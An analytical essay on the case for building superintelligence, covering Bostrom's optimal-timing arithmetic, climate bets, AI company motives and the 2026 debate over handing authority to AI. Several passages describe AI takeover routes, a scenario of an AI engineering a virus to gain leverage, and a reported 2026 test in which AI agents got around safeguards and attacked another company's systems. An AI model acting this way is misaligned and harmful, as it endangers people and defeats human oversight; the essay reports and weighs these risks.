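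A plan to build superintelligence to solve humanity's problems depends on at least four assumptions besides successful alignment. The remaining problems must have solutions that intelligence can find. The superintelligence must arrive before the damage is irreversible. Whoever controls it must want those problems solved, because a superintelligence perfectly aligned with a gang that profits from selling scarce water would help the gang. And people must either carry out its plans or let it do so.

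If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only about a third. The real chances differ from problem to problem. For example, few people would try to block a cure for cancer, but many would resist a plan to divide a river's water.

### Problems that arrive before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster, chemists who search by hand today will make a difference only until then. But other problems may arise before an aligned superintelligence exists. For example, a political leader or the head of an AI company might use a less capable system to seize control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power for itself, because it is easier for an AI to help people who already have some power. If the plotters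 succeeded, they would also control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to remove them.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything. Once one of them has a superintelligence, it has no reason to share. It could then break any earlier promise to do so, which is the commitment problem of the rising state again. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible, though they hope AI could help.

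Human decisions may also be too slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in one decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Superintelligent advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and argue about it.

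Leaders may not want good advice even when it arrives in time. Governments can already consult impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want developers to decide early how AI advisers should behave, including whether to challenge a politician's views and whether to refuse to help anyone seize power. They also want governments to change rules that keep civil servants from using the best models, and to train them to use AI.

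This is a good case against working on alignment alone, but it helps less in choosing what else to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in 1925 even someone trying hard could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges. That favours preparations that would be useful in almost any future, such as more competent officials, over detailed rules for technologies that may never exist.

### What does a year of delay cost?

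About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, even a short delay to prepare for it would lead to a great many avoidable deaths.

Bostrom has given reasons both for building superintelligence quickly and for delaying it. In 2003 he argued that people should build it "with great care, as soon as possible", to reduce the total danger. He thought somebody would probably build it eventually, and that it could protect people from weapons made with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the dangers of both. In another paper that year, he showed that, counting future generations, even a very long delay could in theory be worthwhile if it made a catastrophe less likely. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, summarises the further point that people alive today gain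 from speed, because they may otherwise die before the technology that could save them arrives.

That point is the basis of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching a superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately. Launching it now, rather than never, then raises life expectancy if

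(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The formula assumes that people get the new treatments if the launch goes well. If they have only a chance c of getting them, and otherwise still have 40 years, the 1,400 becomes 1,400c + 40(1 − c). The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different values of c, both for 1,400 years and for Bostrom's more modest case, in which treatment gives people 60 years instead of 40.

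| Chance that people get the treatments | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking for 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

If superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life, doubts about whether anyone would carry out its solutions would have surprisingly little effect on the highest acceptable risk of launching it, unless those doubts were extreme. Slow clinical trials would matter even less. Making everyone wait ten years after the launch for treatment would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 96%. Doubts about whether the solutions would be carried out would matter a great deal, however, if the gain were only 20 extra years.

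In practice, the main choice is when to launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's simplest formula, the best wait is about eight months. If people have only a 10% chance of getting the treatments, the best wait rises to about three years, and if they have a 1% chance, to 13 years. If they are certain to get the treatments but gain only 20 years, it is about 11 years. So the smaller the expected benefit from a superintelligence, the longer it makes sense to work on safety first.

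Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for people who care less about distant years or dislike large gambles, and these changes often lengthen the wait. His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, because they could learn most about its safety by studying the system itself. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by pushing work into military programmes or less careful countries, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

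The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, who would never live if the gamble failed, and that it doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people. The surgery comparison supports him here, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, but a single launch would expose all of them to the same risk.

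### Betting the climate on AI

In October 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made a similar case for building AI data centres despite the energy they use. According to a Business Insider headline, he wanted to go "all in" because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". He preferred to bet on AI solving the problem.

But each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, even when a target is missed. The bet is worth making only if AI can be expected to prevent more emissions than it causes. Suppose new data centres would add 1% to the world's emissions, and a superintelligence might find a way to cut them by 20%. If it has a 50% chance of finding the method in time, and countries have a 10% chance of adopting it, the expected cut is also 1%, which only offsets the added emissions. If the chance of adoption were 50%, the expected cut would be 5%. So, unlike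 in Bostrom's example, moderate doubt about whether people will act can determine whether the bet is worth making.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, argues against betting on superintelligent AI to solve the climate problem. Nobody knows how to build a mind that excels at everything, it argues, and a more limited one might lack the abilities the problem requires. Any solution would also require persuading huge numbers of people and organisations to act against their short-term interests. It would have to be effective, affordable, quick enough and morally acceptable to everyone, and the chapter acknowledges that no such solution may exist.

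The chapter's doubts about what AI can do look weaker after the mathematical results of 2026, but its point about persuading people doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Its requirement that everyone find a solution acceptable is too strict. Solar power spread without universal agreement because it became cheap. The chapter's warning that the attempt to build superintelligence could itself end humanity through climate change seems exaggerated, because data centres cause only a small part of the world's emissions.

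### Is the promise an excuse?

Schmidt's remark could be a rationalisation. If he would want just as many data centres in a world that was meeting its climate goals, the missed goals are not his reason for building them. Nobody can tell from a single remark whether he would. Most of the evidence that people use the promise of superintelligence to justify what they already do consists of single remarks like this one.

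The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accuses chief executives of talking about superintelligence to justify huge new investments, but also says the companies really mean to build it. Häggström suspects that ambition and a desire for glory drive Amodei to hurry, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration whatever its caveats. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's narrow focus on existing people as his overall view.

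Psychologists have studied whether other promised fixes for the climate make people less willing to act. Christine Merk and colleagues reported in 2016 that Germans who learned about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere did not buy fewer carbon offsets. In 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air felt less threatened by climate change, which lowered their support for cutting emissions. Both studies looked at ordinary citizens and technologies other than AI, so they are only a rough guide to how AI companies behave.

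The companies' recent conduct is mixed evidence about their motives. *The AI safety debate* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Altman agreed. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of one kind of training after security incidents. People who used the promise only as an excuse would have had little reason to slow down. But neither company stopped building more powerful models. *Can AI Kill Humans?* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Amodei also told CNN that if they went too slowly, "the wrong people" would be in charge of the technology. That is a reason to keep building even if AI never cures a disease. Having several reasons for the same conduct isn't suspicious in itself, but it makes it harder to tell which of them, if any, is motivating the companies.

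### Is it easier to destroy than to repair?

Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could fix a city's water might also doubt that it could do much harm. In TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, finds it odd to expect AI brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not brilliant enough to escape our control.

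Some bottlenecks would slow a hostile machine as much as a helpful one. It would need materials and experiments to develop a new biological weapon, and it would have to wait just as long for cells to grow. It would also have to work in secret, while a helpful machine could openly ask for laboratories and staff. Killing everyone would be much harder than killing many people, because some people would live in remote places or have time to take shelter.

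Other bottlenecks apply mainly to the helpful machine. An attacker doesn't need to prove to a regulator that a product is safe, or win over a council. It also needs to find only one weakness, while a city's defenders have to protect everything. If a city relies on ten separate defences, each with a 90% chance of holding, there is only a 35% chance that all ten hold. In Benjamin Jones's model, slow tasks limit the pace of research however fast the other tasks become, but an attacker can often choose a method that avoids the slow tasks.

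Software offers many such methods. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got around their safeguards and attacked Hugging Face's systems, without having to wait for a laboratory. AI can also find and repair software flaws quickly, but the owners of the affected computers still have to install the repairs.

Bostrom expects a similar imbalance in the period just before superintelligence. New medicines would need to pass through trials and then reach billions of people, while AI could soon help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, or lead them into a major war by accident. He thinks a sudden change in death rates at that stage would more likely be a rise than a fall. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short, since more advanced AI might reduce these dangers. The argument works only if more advanced AI would create less danger than it removed.

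In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared in a data centre. He doesn't think their lack of bodies would offer much protection. They could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and might also act through people, who already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. He also accepts that the speed of the physical world may limit such an AI. That limit is compatible with his warning, because taking over existing machines requires less new science than curing ageing.

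A hostile machine would still need people to help it, obey it or fail to notice what it was doing. But it might need only a few people, while a reformer has to deal with everyone who can block the reform. In one scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, because it knows people will turn to it for cures. The AI would have to design such a virus without many failed experiments, so Kelly's objection to miracle cures applies here too. The way the AI gains influence is more believable, since it only has to offer people something they badly want.

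The reviewer at The Argument adds that even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence might fail because people wouldn't follow it. They already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it. The difficulty of getting people to carry out good plans therefore reduces both the benefits of a superintelligence and our protection against it. Anyone who doubts the benefits for this reason should be more cautious about building one.

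### Who should make the decisions?

Good plans would fail less often if people let a superintelligence make the decisions. AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who defend this view often argue that once the evidence shows self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Mills relied on unnamed people who knew about discussions inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

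Rivals objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that people in AI safety very commonly expect a handover, though not all welcome it.

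Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that people have defended autocracy since ancient times by saying that it makes better or faster decisions, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

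Anthropic's CEO distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation would often save lives. Axios's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* reports that he also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praised human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its original report, saying it "speaks for itself".

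Amodei's earlier remarks mostly fit his distinction. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, which Mills cites, he favoured letting AI decide where lives or safety are at stake. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on their judgments of what it makes sense to reward in people. Distributing resources this way is much closer to governing than driving a car is, even if, as he added, those judgments came from human values.

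Giving an AI a task is easiest to distinguish from letting it govern when people agree on what counts as success. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, so they can compare a machine's safety record with that of human drivers. People don't agree on which patient should receive a kidney or which district should get water pipes first. A city could therefore let an AI find leaks and run the pumps while its council decides which districts get pipes first.

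Even then, a city might give up more control than it intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could hand over one function after another to more competent machines, each time by choice, until they had little influence left. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. The city's councillors might still vote on every water plan, but they would have to rely on another machine to evaluate them.
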